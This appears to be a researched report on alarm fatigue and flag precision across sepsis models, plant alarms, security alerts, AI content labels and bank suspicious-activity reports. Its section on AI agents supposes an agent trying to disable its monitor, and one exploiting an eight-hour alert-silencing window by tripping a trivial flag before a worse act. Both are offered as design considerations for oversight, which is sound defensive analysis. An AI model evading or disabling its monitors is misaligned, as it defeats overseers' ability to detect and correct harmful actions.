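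According to NHLBI, the US heart, lung and blood institute, the model raised alerts on 18% of patients and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. Patient Safety Solutions puts the model's precision at 12% and its false-positive rate at 17%. The likelihood ratio of an alert was therefore about 2, the same as for the loose monitor in the invented example of 10,000 agent sessions. The absence of an alert was very informative for that monitor, but here it lowered the odds of sepsis by only about 20%. In only 7% of sepsis cases, the model flagged a patient whom clinicians had not already treated promptly.

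The researchers and Epic also differed on what counted as a correct prediction. One of the researchers told the University of Michigan that Epic's own, more favourable analysis wasn't wrong, because the company defined the onset of sepsis differently.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) explains that each hospital system trains this version on local data. By August 2025, 731 hospitals used it, while more than 100 health-care organisations still ran the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. In each system, they chose the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

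| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score needed for an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Base rate of sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| False-positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Likelihood ratio of an alert | 3.5 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Sepsis alerts were three times as informative at MetroHealth as in Oregon, but a smaller share of MetroHealth's alerts were true because sepsis was rarer at MetroHealth. Alert thresholds also didn't carry over from one hospital to another. Emory used a threshold of 37 and would have had many more alerts at Michigan's threshold of 14.

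The new version is clearly better, since the original had a precision of only 7% to 14% at the same detection rate. But the 60% detection rate excludes patients who developed sepsis within the first hour, before the model had a blood count to use. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model detected about 42% of the total there.

The test is also partly circular, and AI monitoring could easily have the same problem. A patient counted as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt those orders, which then help to confirm the alert, while a case that nobody treated doesn't count as a miss. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new version arrived, which suggests the effect was small.

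In a randomised trial published in 2022, Tarabichi and colleagues measured whether a sepsis warning system in an emergency department helped patients. When the system alerted both doctors and pharmacists, patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours instead of 3.0. Sepsis alerts can evidently be worth having even at modest precision, if someone is ready to act on them.

### How many alarms one plant operator can handle

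Refineries and chemical plants have numerical limits on alarms. The best known are in EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of industrial equipment users, and ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation. Both reserve the word "alarm" for something that needs a timely response from the operator. Anything else belongs in a log or on an ordinary display.

When a plant is running steadily, one operator should get about one alarm every ten minutes, or roughly 150 a day. Under ISA-18.2, the most an operator can manage is about twice that, or roughly 300 a day. More than ten alarms in ten minutes is a flood, and floods should take up less than 1% of the time. With three levels of priority, about 80% of alarms should be low, 15% medium and 5% high. A San Francisco nurse with two patients would hear 374 alarms a day, which is more than the maximum for a plant operator.

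These limits are rules of thumb from industrial experience, not from trials. An accident at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 did the most to establish the need for them. A lightning storm upset the plant, and a valve stuck shut while the control system showed it as open. Operators kept pumping liquid into a vessel that couldn't drain. About five hours later, a pipe failed and released some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded and injured 26 people, none of them seriously. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace-safety regulator, investigated.

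In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. The priorities helped little because 87% of the plant's 2,040 alarms were rated "high". Seeing a label that common can raise the probability that an alarm is critical by a factor of at most 1.15 (1 divided by 0.87).

False alarms were probably not the main problem at Milford Haven. One upset can set off hundreds of correct alarms as its effects spread through a plant. The operators also had no display comparing the flow into the vessel with the flow out, which more accurate alarms would not have fixed.

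### Correct alerts about harmless activity

Security teams handle alert numbers closest to those that AI monitoring may produce. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from a US supercomputing centre. They sorted the 14.4 million from December 2020 to July 2022 by cause.

| Cause of the alert | Share |
|---|---|
| Successful attack | 0.01% |
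| Failed attack | 27% |
| Correct alert about harmless activity | 49% |
| Unknown | 24% |

Only 1,114 alerts, about one in 13,000, were tied to successful attacks, the kind of imbalance Axelsson had warned of. One break-in in November 2021 set off 1,101 alerts, so it seems to account for nearly all of the 1,114. Without it, the share would have been about one in a million.

In that break-in, no alert sounded when the attacker entered a database server through an account with no password. Alerts began two minutes later, when the attacker used the server to scan other machines, but more than three hours passed before an analyst cut the server off. An attacker who did not scan other machines might have stayed unnoticed. Although the centre had far too many alerts, four of the 11 successful attacks in the period with alert records left no trace in the network alerts.

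Reliable figures for how many alerts nobody investigates are hard to find. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, define an uninvestigated rate, the share of alerts that get no decision, but the backlogs they describe come from industry reports. A rough calculation is possible for the supercomputing centre, where automatic blocking left about 13,800 alerts a day for a team of nine. At one minute per alert, each member would have had to work more than 25 hours a day, so the team can't have looked at most of those alerts individually.

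Security analysts distinguish a wrong alert from a *benign trigger*, which is a correct alert about activity the organisation accepts. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 security staff and interviewed 21. The 99% in the title is one interviewee's estimate, and the study attributes most of the alarms described as "false" to benign triggers. A typical benign trigger correctly reports an outdated version of Java that a company has decided to keep. In one case of wrong alerts, a customer sold drop-leaf tables, and each sale set off an alarm for a database attack because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data.

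A better rule could distinguish a mention of furniture from a database command. But the Java rule, like Claude Code's original approval prompt, has no errors to correct, so someone has to specify the machines where the company has accepted the risk.

That knowledge is often in an analyst's head. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 security staff real alarms from their own workplace. Staff correctly judged whether an alarm was a real problem in 83% of cases, but could seldom give a correct justification. The 83% is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the alarms were false, since someone who called every alarm false would also score well if most were. Without correct justifications, a colleague or a program trained on these decisions can't learn the reasons for them.

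### Fewer alarms, but better outcomes?

Removing alarms can improve the usual measures without changing anyone's behaviour. In one study that Ancker and colleagues cite, pharmacists overrode 93% of drug alerts before their hospital retired the irrelevant ones, and 86% afterwards. Suppose the hospital had removed half of all alerts, and pharmacists would have overridden every one of those. Of every 100 original alerts, 50 would remain, and pharmacists would override 43 of them, or 86%. They would accept the same seven alerts as before. They would save time, but the drop in the override rate can't show that they read the remaining alerts more carefully.

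Delays can prevent alarms for events that end by themselves. In the San Francisco study, one cardiac unit used an alarm for signs that the heart was short of blood. Under the accepted definition, these signs must last at least a minute, but 91% of the 6,196 alarms lasted no longer than that. Waiting a minute would have prevented those alarms, but staff would have heard the others a minute later.

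Security researchers have automated more of the work of reviewing alerts. DeepCASE, a system described in Ndichu and colleagues' survey, groups alerts by the events that came before them, so an analyst can judge a whole group at once.

| Change | Effect on alarms or workload | Effect on outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Second version of the sepsis model (Wong and colleagues) | Precision roughly doubled | Deaths not measured |
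| Silencing a patient's sepsis alerts for eight hours after each one (Wong and colleagues) | Large fall in a simulation, but precision still low | Not tested |
| One-minute delay on the cardiac alarm (from Drew and colleagues' data) | 91% fewer | Not tested |
| Automatic blocking of network addresses (Yang and colleagues) | 45% of alerts needed no person | Not measured separately |
| Judging security alerts in groups (Ndichu and colleagues) | 90.5% less work for analysts | Risk rated too low in under 0.001% of cases |
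| Sepsis alerts to doctors and pharmacists (Tarabichi and colleagues) | Not aimed at cutting alerts | Antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner |

DeepCASE's error rate of 0.001% is low, but successful attacks are also rare. If that rate is a share of all alerts, and 0.01% of a centre's alerts are tied to successful attacks, the errors could include a tenth of those alerts. A filter for rare events therefore needs a separate error rate for those events.

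Condensing alerts can also destroy evidence. The supercomputing centre's software combined many scans by one attacker into a single alert and dropped the list of targets, so only 52% of the alerts identified a victim. Yang and colleagues recovered many of the missing victims from connection logs, which the centre keeps for only two years. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) describes an objection to relying on such filters at all, which is that they are "end of pipe" solutions that process the excess alerts while overly broad detection rules keep producing them.

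Field evidence is thin in both medicine and security. Ndichu and colleagues found that few of the 87 core studies in their survey tested a system in real operations. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) describes tiered alerts and learned suppression as feasible in single-site studies. PSNet reports that a US veterans' health programme combined several recommended changes with training but reduced alerts only slightly. Researchers also don't agree on how to measure the harm. According to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023), most people accept that more alarms cause more fatigue, but nobody has established by how much.

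### What carries over to AI agents

Checking where alarms come from should carry over well to AI oversight. If one patient can cause 45% of the checked alarms, one badly configured project or faulty tool can cause a similar share of an AI monitor's flags. An organisation should count flags by source before it buys a better monitor or hires more reviewers. It should also group flags that come from one incident, as the explosion at Milford Haven suggests, and show reviewers what the agent has done overall.

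Benign triggers will probably be common too. For example, an agent that reads a password file may have permission to do so. A record of permissions, like a list of planned tests, would let reviewers resolve many such flags, and they should write down why they dismissed the others.

Failed attempts, however, mean something different when they come from an organisation's own agent. A research centre on the open internet can treat most failed attacks as background noise, because strangers scan it all day. But if an organisation's own agent tries to disable its monitor and a permission check stops it, the attempt is strong evidence about what the agent may do next, even though it did no damage. Filing it with harmless events would discard one of the organisation's most useful flags.

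Hospitals can also find out whether an alarm was correct, which AI overseers may not be able to do. Staff can check whether a heart has stopped, and even with sepsis, whose definition is disputed, tests and the course of the illness soon provide more evidence. An agent that deleted a database may have misunderstood the request or intended harm, and its later behaviour may never reveal which. Reviewers can therefore measure precision more easily by judging whether an action exceeded the agent's permission than by judging what the agent intended. This narrower measure will miss an agent that pursues a bad aim through permitted steps.

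Patients don't adapt to alarms, either, but an AI agent might. If it learned that the monitor stays silent for eight hours after an alert, it could set off a trivial flag before doing something worse. Security teams face opponents who adapt, so their experience is the better guide here. A one-minute delay is also risky when a single command can do lasting damage. An operator of AI agents can still silence repeated notifications, as long as the monitor keeps recording and any new or more serious kind of flag gets through at once.

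## What does a content label tell people when most content carries one?

People learn very little about any one item from a label that most content carries, and a missing label can mislead them. An "AI-generated" label describes only how someone made a picture, video or text, but readers often take it as a hint that the content is false. A true news story can have an AI illustration, and a genuine photograph of one war can circulate as a picture of another.

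Most content doesn't have a label yet, except in some places. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, collected 10,722 posts from four platforms, using search terms such as "flood", "war" and "deepfake". Labels appeared on 34% of the Instagram posts, 21% of those on TikTok, 12% on YouTube and 5% on X. Of the Instagram posts found with AI-related search terms, 74% had one. Because the posts were chosen by search term, these figures are a poor guide to whole platforms, but people who look for AI content on Instagram probably already see labels on most of it.

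### What people infer from a label

In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people in the US and the EU whether the claims in 24 simulated social media posts were true. Twelve posts had AI-generated images and twelve had human-made ones, and half the claims in each set were true. One group saw no labels, another saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image, and another saw labels that were wrong for a third of the posts.

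In both labelled groups, half of the labelled claims were false, and so were half of the unlabelled ones. The label therefore gave no evidence about whether a claim was false (its likelihood ratio was 1), but participants relied on it anyway. They rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. However, the labelled groups also believed fewer true claims with AI images and more false claims with human-made images.

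Overall, labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. On a scale where 0 is guessing, their average score was 0.41 with labels and 0.47 without, a difference that was barely statistically significant. This is reasonable evidence that labels don't make people think harder about whether a claim is true, but weaker evidence that they do harm overall. In real feeds, AI images may accompany false claims more often than human-made images do, in which case relying on the label would work better than it did here.

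In other experiments, too, labels lowered people's opinion of content. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested a nationally representative sample of UK adults. An AI label made one-sided and balanced pieces seem less accurate by about the same amount, but had few other effects. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosing AI use reduced trust, whether or not people had already suspected it.

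The evidence on what people do after seeing a label is mixed. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite one study that found no effect on engagement and another that found no significant effect on willingness to share. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite two newer studies in which people engaged less with labelled posts. They also cite Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), who found that deepfake videos influenced people despite a warning.

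### How light editing emptied Meta's label

In May 2024 Meta began putting a "Made with AI" label on posts, according to its own account in Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*. Its systems looked for signals that AI tools and editing software leave in a file. Photographers soon found the label on real photographs. Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers* describes tests in which editing a "tiny speck" with an AI tool in Photoshop triggered the label.

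Meta conceded that minor retouching had triggered the label, and in July it changed the wording to "AI info", which people could click for details. PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes 'Made with AI' Label to 'AI Info' After Widespread Backlash* (2024) objected that the system would still seem to punish photographers who used Photoshop. The new wording was more accurate, but the label still appeared on the same posts, so it was no more help in telling a retouched photograph from a fabricated event.

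Suppose 10 of every 1,000 realistic pictures show an event that never happened, and AI tools lightly retouched another 200. If all 210 carry the label, about 5% of labelled pictures are fabrications, compared with 1% of all pictures. The label has a likelihood ratio of about 5, which is weak but useful. Now suppose phones and editing programs start using AI by default, so that 900 pictures have light AI edits. The label then appears on 910 pictures, of which 1.1% are fabrications, and its likelihood ratio falls to 1.1.

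Meta later adopted a better solution by changing which posts carry a visible label. According to a Meta help page, the company now treats content created with AI separately from content only modified with it. In Rijsbosch and colleagues' sample, 60% of Instagram's AI labels were directly visible, and the rest appeared only in the post's description. Hiding some labels should make the visible ones more informative, as long as the hidden ones are mostly on trivial edits. But using AI to erase a weapon from someone's hand is also a modification, and it may deceive people more than a wholly generated landscape.

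### What a missing label means

Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, studied how warnings on some items affect people's view of items without one. According to MIT News, they ran two online experiments with 6,739 US residents, who saw true and false headlines laid out as Facebook posts. Warnings on some false headlines made people a little less likely to believe those headlines, but more likely to believe the headlines without a warning, including false ones that nobody had checked. In the second experiment, the same pattern appeared in what people would consider sharing.

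It can be sensible to trust a headline because it has no warning. If fact-checkers examine every headline, one without a warning has passed the check, but if they examine only a few, a missing warning means almost nothing. Readers can't tell how many headlines are checked, and they trust unmarked ones too much when they assume that checkers cover more than they do. Marking some true headlines "Verified" removed this effect, because readers could then see that an unmarked headline was unchecked. Explaining the labeling policy seems to work less well. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites research in which the effect survived such an explanation.

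Those experiments used warnings about falsehood, not labels about AI. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found a similar effect, with participants believing more false claims when these came with unlabelled, human-made images. Altay and Gilardi found no such effect in an earlier experiment with labelled news headlines, so the effect may depend on the kind of content.

For AI labels, the size of the mistake depends on coverage, meaning the share of AI-made posts that carry a label. Suppose 60% of posts are AI-made and no human-made post has a label. With coverage c, the chance that an unlabelled post is AI-made is:

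0.6 × (1 − c) / (0.6 × (1 − c) + 0.4)

| Coverage of AI-made posts | Share of all posts with a label | Chance that an unlabelled post is AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 60% |
| 30% | 18% | 51% |
| 60% | 36% | 38% |
| 90% | 54% | 13% |
| 99% | 59% | 1.5% |

If 30% of AI-made posts are labelled, an unlabelled post is still AI-made about half the time. A reader who assumes that 90% are labelled would put the chance at 13%. Labels therefore mislead people most when they are familiar enough to trust but still missing from most AI content.

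Coverage has improved but remains patchy. In October 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted 516 AI-made images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169. In Indicator's second test, reported in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, at 67%, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 items. In September 2026 Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded files from ten AI tools, and the platforms labelled 36 of 59 (61%), including 14 of 17 on Instagram. The tests used different platforms and tools, so they don't measure a trend precisely.

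The testers also left the files' AI signals in place, which someone trying to deceive people might not do. Rijsbosch and colleagues had experts examine 500 of the posts they had collected. Among posts from searches on sensitive topics, the experts found 43 deepfakes, meaning realistic fabricated or altered content that could pass as genuine. Only 14 (33%) had a label. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 48%. The sample also leaves out any deepfakes good enough to fool the experts.

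### When a label becomes a sign of honesty

Uneven coverage can make labeled posts less likely to be misleading than unlabeled ones, the reverse of what happens with even coverage. Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 posts are AI-made, and 5% of the AI-made posts and 2% of the human-made ones are misleading. In total, 380 posts, or 3.8%, are misleading. The table compares even coverage with coverage that is lower for misleading posts because their creators remove the signals that trigger a label.

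| | Labels on 90% of all AI-made posts | Labels on 90% of honest AI-made posts and a third of misleading ones |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with a label | 5,400 | 5,230 |
| Misleading posts among them | 270 (5.0%) | 100 (1.9%) |
| Posts without a label | 4,600 | 4,770 |
| Misleading posts among them | 110 (2.4%) | 280 (5.9%) |
| Likelihood ratio of a label for "misleading" | 1.3 | 0.5 |

With even coverage, a label raises the chance that a post is misleading from 3.8% to 5%, which is hardly worth a reader's attention. With uneven coverage, a labelled post is less likely to be misleading than an unlabelled one, so a reader who distrusts labelled posts and relaxes about the others would be wrong to do either.

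These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real share of misleading posts in either group. But a modest gap in coverage is enough to cause the reversal, and the audit found a gap in that direction. Platforms labelled AI content from AI-related searches, where creators were mostly open about using AI, much more often than AI content from searches on sensitive topics.

### Hardly anyone has tested crowded labels

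None of these experiments shows how people respond as labels become more common. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment, half of the posts had a label in both labelled groups, and the median session lasted ten minutes. They leave repeated exposure to future research. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies the share of labelled posts from rare to nearly universal.

The closest evidence is a study of Airbnb host profiles by Jakesch and colleagues, summarised in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*. Participants read identical human-written profiles and were told that either a person or an AI had written them. Being told that an AI wrote a profile lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mix of human-written and AI-written profiles. If the same holds for content labels, distrust of labelled content should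 fade as the share of content with labels approaches 100%, because readers will have little unlabelled content to compare it with. The study compared only mixed and uniform sets, so it can't show whether the change would be gradual or at what share it would begin.

People pay less attention to security warnings they see repeatedly, which suggests that they would also notice a common label less. Attitudes to AI might change too. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suspect that people discount labelled content partly because they dislike AI, and that the study's results could differ in a few years if AI images become ordinary.

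A platform could answer much of this question in a month by randomly assigning users to feeds in which 5%, 50% or 95% of posts carry a label, inserting the same test posts into each feed, and asking users which claims they believe. It should also ask about unlabelled posts, where most of the harm may occur.

### What the law now requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies that provide generative AI to put a machine-readable mark on synthetic images, audio, video and text. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Deployers, meaning those who use an AI system, must visibly disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest.

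The duty to label content visibly is much narrower than the duty to mark it in machine-readable form. According to Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*, it doesn't cover wholly fantastical pictures, product descriptions or fiction. Text is exempt if a competent person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Spell-checking, minor cropping and other standard editing don't require even the machine-readable mark, which should prevent a repeat of the Meta case involving a tiny speck. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

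This division is sensible because machines don't start ignoring marks when they become common. It could fail if platforms turn every machine-readable mark into a visible label, as Meta did in 2024. It also leaves gaps. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that the Act exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity, which may include many of those who post deepfakes. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* adds that content from before 2 August 2026 doesn't generally need a label. People will therefore learn even less from a missing label on an old picture than from one on a new picture.

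A separate law, the Digital Services Act, lists prominent markings on deepfakes as one way for the largest platforms to reduce serious risks to society, but it doesn't directly require the markings.

A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply with Article 50. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content*. For images, audio and video, signatories must use both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. They must also offer a way to detect their marks, usually for free, and make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027.

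Google and Meta both signed the EU AI Act Code of Practice, and both warned about too many labels. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Massin (2026) wrote that people would find it harder to get clear context if overlapping labels flooded online content. *Meta faces 3 turnover fines in 5 days* (PPC Land, 2026) reports a similar warning from Meta. Both companies have an interest in lighter rules, but Meta's experience in 2024 suggests that the worry is reasonable.

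California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as Article 50, after the legislature postponed it from January. It applies to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Their providers must embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, and offer a free tool for detecting it. They must also give users the option of adding a visible label. From January 2027 large platforms must let people inspect the origin data in the content they see, and from 2028 new cameras and phones must be able to record such data. The Act therefore mainly requires records that people can check when they want to, rather than labels in every feed.

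### Forty years of warnings in California

California has a much older labelling law, Proposition 65, which voters approved in 1986. It requires businesses with ten or more employees to warn people before exposing them to any of about 900 chemicals that the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm. For a chemical that causes cancer, a business needs no warning if it can show that a lifetime of exposure would cause no more than one extra case in 100,000 people. A business can be sued for leaving out a required warning, but adding an unnecessary one costs very little, so warnings appear in car parks, hotels, restaurants and theme parks.

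The standard warning doesn't show how large the exposure is, so a shopper can't use it to tell a trace amount from a serious hazard. In 2018 a Los Angeles judge ruled that coffee sellers had to warn customers about acrylamide, which forms when beans roast. California exempted coffee the following year, after concluding that drinking it posed no significant cancer risk. The state has also made the warnings more specific, and from 2028 even the short version on products must name at least one chemical.

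Proposition 65 seems to have worked better on manufacturers than on shoppers. Gillette, for example, removed a toxic solvent from its Liquid Paper correction fluid instead of labelling the bottle. In 2024 Kristin Knox of the Silent Spring Institute and colleagues compared levels of chemicals in Americans' blood and urine before and after California listed them. Levels of many had fallen, both in California and across the country. The decline is consistent with companies reformulating products they sold nationally, but other regulations and changes in taste could also have caused it. Some close substitutes for listed chemicals became more common.

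A warning that nobody reads can still do some good if producers change their products to avoid it. For example, a company that removes lead to avoid a Proposition 65 warning makes its product safer. AI labels are less likely to have this effect. A photographer can avoid one by giving up a harmless retouching tool, which makes nothing safer, and a propagandist can avoid one by taking a screenshot, which removes the metadata. If labelled posts attract less engagement, even honest creators have a reason to hide their use of AI.

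### Other ways to mark content

Platforms could label only misleading content. Readers care about whether content is misleading, and these labels would stay rare enough to notice. But someone has to judge each claim, and Pennycook and colleagues note that producing misinformation is much easier than debunking it. If fact-checkers correctly labelled 30 of the 380 misleading posts in the earlier example, an unlabelled post would still have a 3.5% chance of being misleading, compared with 3.8% before. The harm could easily outweigh this slight improvement if readers assumed that every unlabelled post had been checked.

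Graded labels carry more information than a single label. The EU offers one icon for AI-generated content, another for AI-modified content, and a basic icon. According to CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content*, user tests found that people recognised the basic icon more easily with a word such as "modified" beside it. In comments on a draft of the EU code, Miotto and Helberger welcomed the distinction between generated and modified content, because people may assume that "AI-generated" content involved no human work. They also cited research in which detailed disclosures reduced trust, and warned that too much information can lead people to ignore a label.

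A grade should depend on whether an edit changes what the picture shows, not on how much of the picture AI edited. The EU's guidelines treat colour adjustments as standard editing, but not the removal or insertion of objects. This distinction is difficult to apply consistently. Rijsbosch and colleagues' coders used a detailed codebook based on those guidelines, but their agreement on the main categories was only 0.59 to 0.69, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

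Provenance records avoid most of the crowding that visible labels cause. The best-known standard, C2PA, attaches a signed history to a file, recording the tool that made it and later edits. Every file can carry this history without distracting viewers, much as an industrial plant logs minor events without sounding an alarm. A platform could then show a prominent label only on realistic pictures of events that never happened, and leave the full history a click away.

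At present, the records are often lost when content is shared online. Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their test posts and found that the platforms had removed most of the original signals. The main exceptions were signals that Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools could still detect. This supports the EU code's demand for a watermark as well as metadata. Platforms also miss some signals that are still present. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* reports that Instagram recognised some images from Meta's AI tool that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

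Someone who wants to deceive has good reason to remove an AI label, but a news photographer has good reason to keep a mark showing that a photo is authentic. An authenticity mark is also useful long before it is common. Suppose 60% of posts are AI-made, and the mark appears on 30% of human-made posts and, by mistake or forgery, on 1% of AI-made ones. A marked post then has a 95% chance of being human-made, compared with 40% for posts in general. An unmarked post still has a 32% chance, so readers shouldn't treat a missing mark as evidence of fakery. They might anyway, which would harm people with older cameras or good reasons to hide where they took a picture.

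YouTube already shows "Captured with a camera" on videos whose records confirm it. Even a perfect record can't show that a caption is true. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that real photographs shown out of context or cropped deceptively are still a serious problem, and a mark of authenticity might make them more convincing. A news organisation could reduce that risk by putting the picture's time and place in the signed record, so readers can check them against the caption.

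## Why do systems come to flag more than anyone can use?

Systems come to flag too much mainly because the people who raise flags don't have to read them. A bank or an online platform gets blamed for the cases it misses, but its false alarms take up the time of someone else, such as a police officer or a volunteer programmer.

Suppose raising a flag costs the sender $1, and missing a bad item costs the sender $10,000. The sender does best by flagging anything with more than a one in 10,000 chance of being bad. But if each flag also takes $50 of someone else's time, and $10,000 is the full harm of a miss, an item is worth flagging only if its chance of being bad is above 51 in 10,000, or about one in 200. Flagging items between those two thresholds costs more than it saves, but the sender doesn't bear the loss. California's Proposition 65 warnings multiply for the same reason.

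### A bank that reports everything

US banks must send the government a suspicious activity report about any transaction they consider suspicious. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) presents the first formal model of how fines for failing to report affect what the government learns.

In the model, a transaction is either money laundering or legitimate. The bank can pay to monitor it for an imperfect signal of which it is, and then decides whether to file a report. The authority sees only whether a report exists, not how suspicious the bank was, and chooses how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it finds laundering that the bank didn't report, but never for reporting an innocent customer.

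In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 transactions are laundering, and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time for both laundering and legitimate transactions. Monitoring costs the bank $10 per transaction, and each report costs $100. The authority investigates harder when laundering is more likely. For simplicity, the example assumes that the authority's chance of uncovering the truth about a transaction equals the probability, given what it knows, that the transaction is laundering.

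If the bank reports only transactions with a bad signal, it reports 90 launderers and 90 innocent customers. Half the reported transactions are laundering, so the authority uncovers the truth about half of them and catches 45 launderers. Only ten of the 820 unreported transactions (1.22%) are laundering, so the authority uncovers the truth about 1.22% of the unreported transactions.

Should the bank also report a transaction with a good signal? If it doesn't, it pays a fine only if the transaction is laundering *and* the authority finds out. Staying silent is therefore cheaper than reporting as long as:

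fine < $100 / (0.0122 × 0.0122), or about $672,000

With a higher fine, the bank reports everything. If the fine is below about $25,500, the bank would save money by not monitoring at all, and the model assumes that a bank can't report without monitoring.

| | Bank doesn't monitor | Bank reports bad signals | Bank reports everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 0 | 180 | 1,000 |
| Precision of the reports | – | 50% | 10% |
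| Likelihood ratio of a report | – | 9 | 1 |
| Launderers caught | 10 | 45 | 10 |

On average, the authority uncovers the truth about 100 transactions in every column. When the bank reports everything, the authority cannot tell which 100 to choose, so it catches no more launderers than it would with no reports. Society is worse off than it would be with no fines, because the bank has paid for monitoring and for 1,000 reports that contain no useful information.

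In the model, fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful. The authority then investigates harder and is more likely to discover what the bank left out, so the same fine is a stronger threat. If the harm in the example rose by half, the highest workable fine would drop from $672,000 to about $448,000.

In the model, there is also a problem when reports are too cheap: no fine can make the bank both monitor and report selectively. Suppose software cuts the cost of a report from $100 to $1. The bank now reports everything once the fine exceeds about $6,700, but monitoring is only worthwhile if the fine is at least about $9,300. A fee of $1 per report would fix this, because any fine between about $9,400 and $13,400 would then make the bank do both. Takáts proposes such a fee and suggests returning the money to the banking industry, since the fee is meant to make banks think before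 they file. Other remedies in the paper are lower fines and a "safe harbour", a period in which a bank with a good reporting record faces no fines.

The model's weakest assumption is that a report is just a yes or no. Real reports run to several pages, and a bank could grade its suspicion so that the authority knew which reports to read first. But a sender who fears blame for missing a real case has the same reason to inflate the grade as to file the report. The refinery at Milford Haven, for example, rated 87% of its alarms "high".

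### Do real banks behave this way?

US figures from 1996 to 2004 fit the model. Fines and restitution for money laundering rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. The number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN, the US Treasury office that collects the reports, complained in 2005 of "defensive filing" by banks that reported transactions whether or not they were suspicious.

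Fewer prosecutions could also mean that reporting had deterred launderers. Takáts argues against this using estimates that the volume of laundering barely changed, but these are rough because criminals hide what they launder. Prosecutors may have had other priorities after the attacks of September 2001. Two trends over eight years aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, and FinCEN's complaint is better evidence than the prosecution figures.

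The main evidence on the other side comes from Italy. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks' reports before and after inspections by the authorities. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authority followed up, and the increase wasn't limited to low-quality reports. This is compatible with Takáts's model, which also predicts that pressure helps at first. Inspectors can also look at how a bank monitors its customers, which may encourage better work in a way that fines for missed cases don't. A rise in reports after a crackdown therefore doesn't prove that the extra reports are uninformative.

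The pressure in the US has not eased. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports that year, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, and FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in three cases. The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank that opposes this kind of financial surveillance, objects that FinCEN still doesn't publish all the data needed to judge whether the reports are worth their cost. It seems right on this point, since the number of reports doesn't measure their precision.

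### Reports of child abuse material

US law requires online platforms to report suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to police. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports in 2025. NCMEC escalated just over 53,000, or about one in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger. More than 10% of the reports from companies contained too little information to show where the offence took place.

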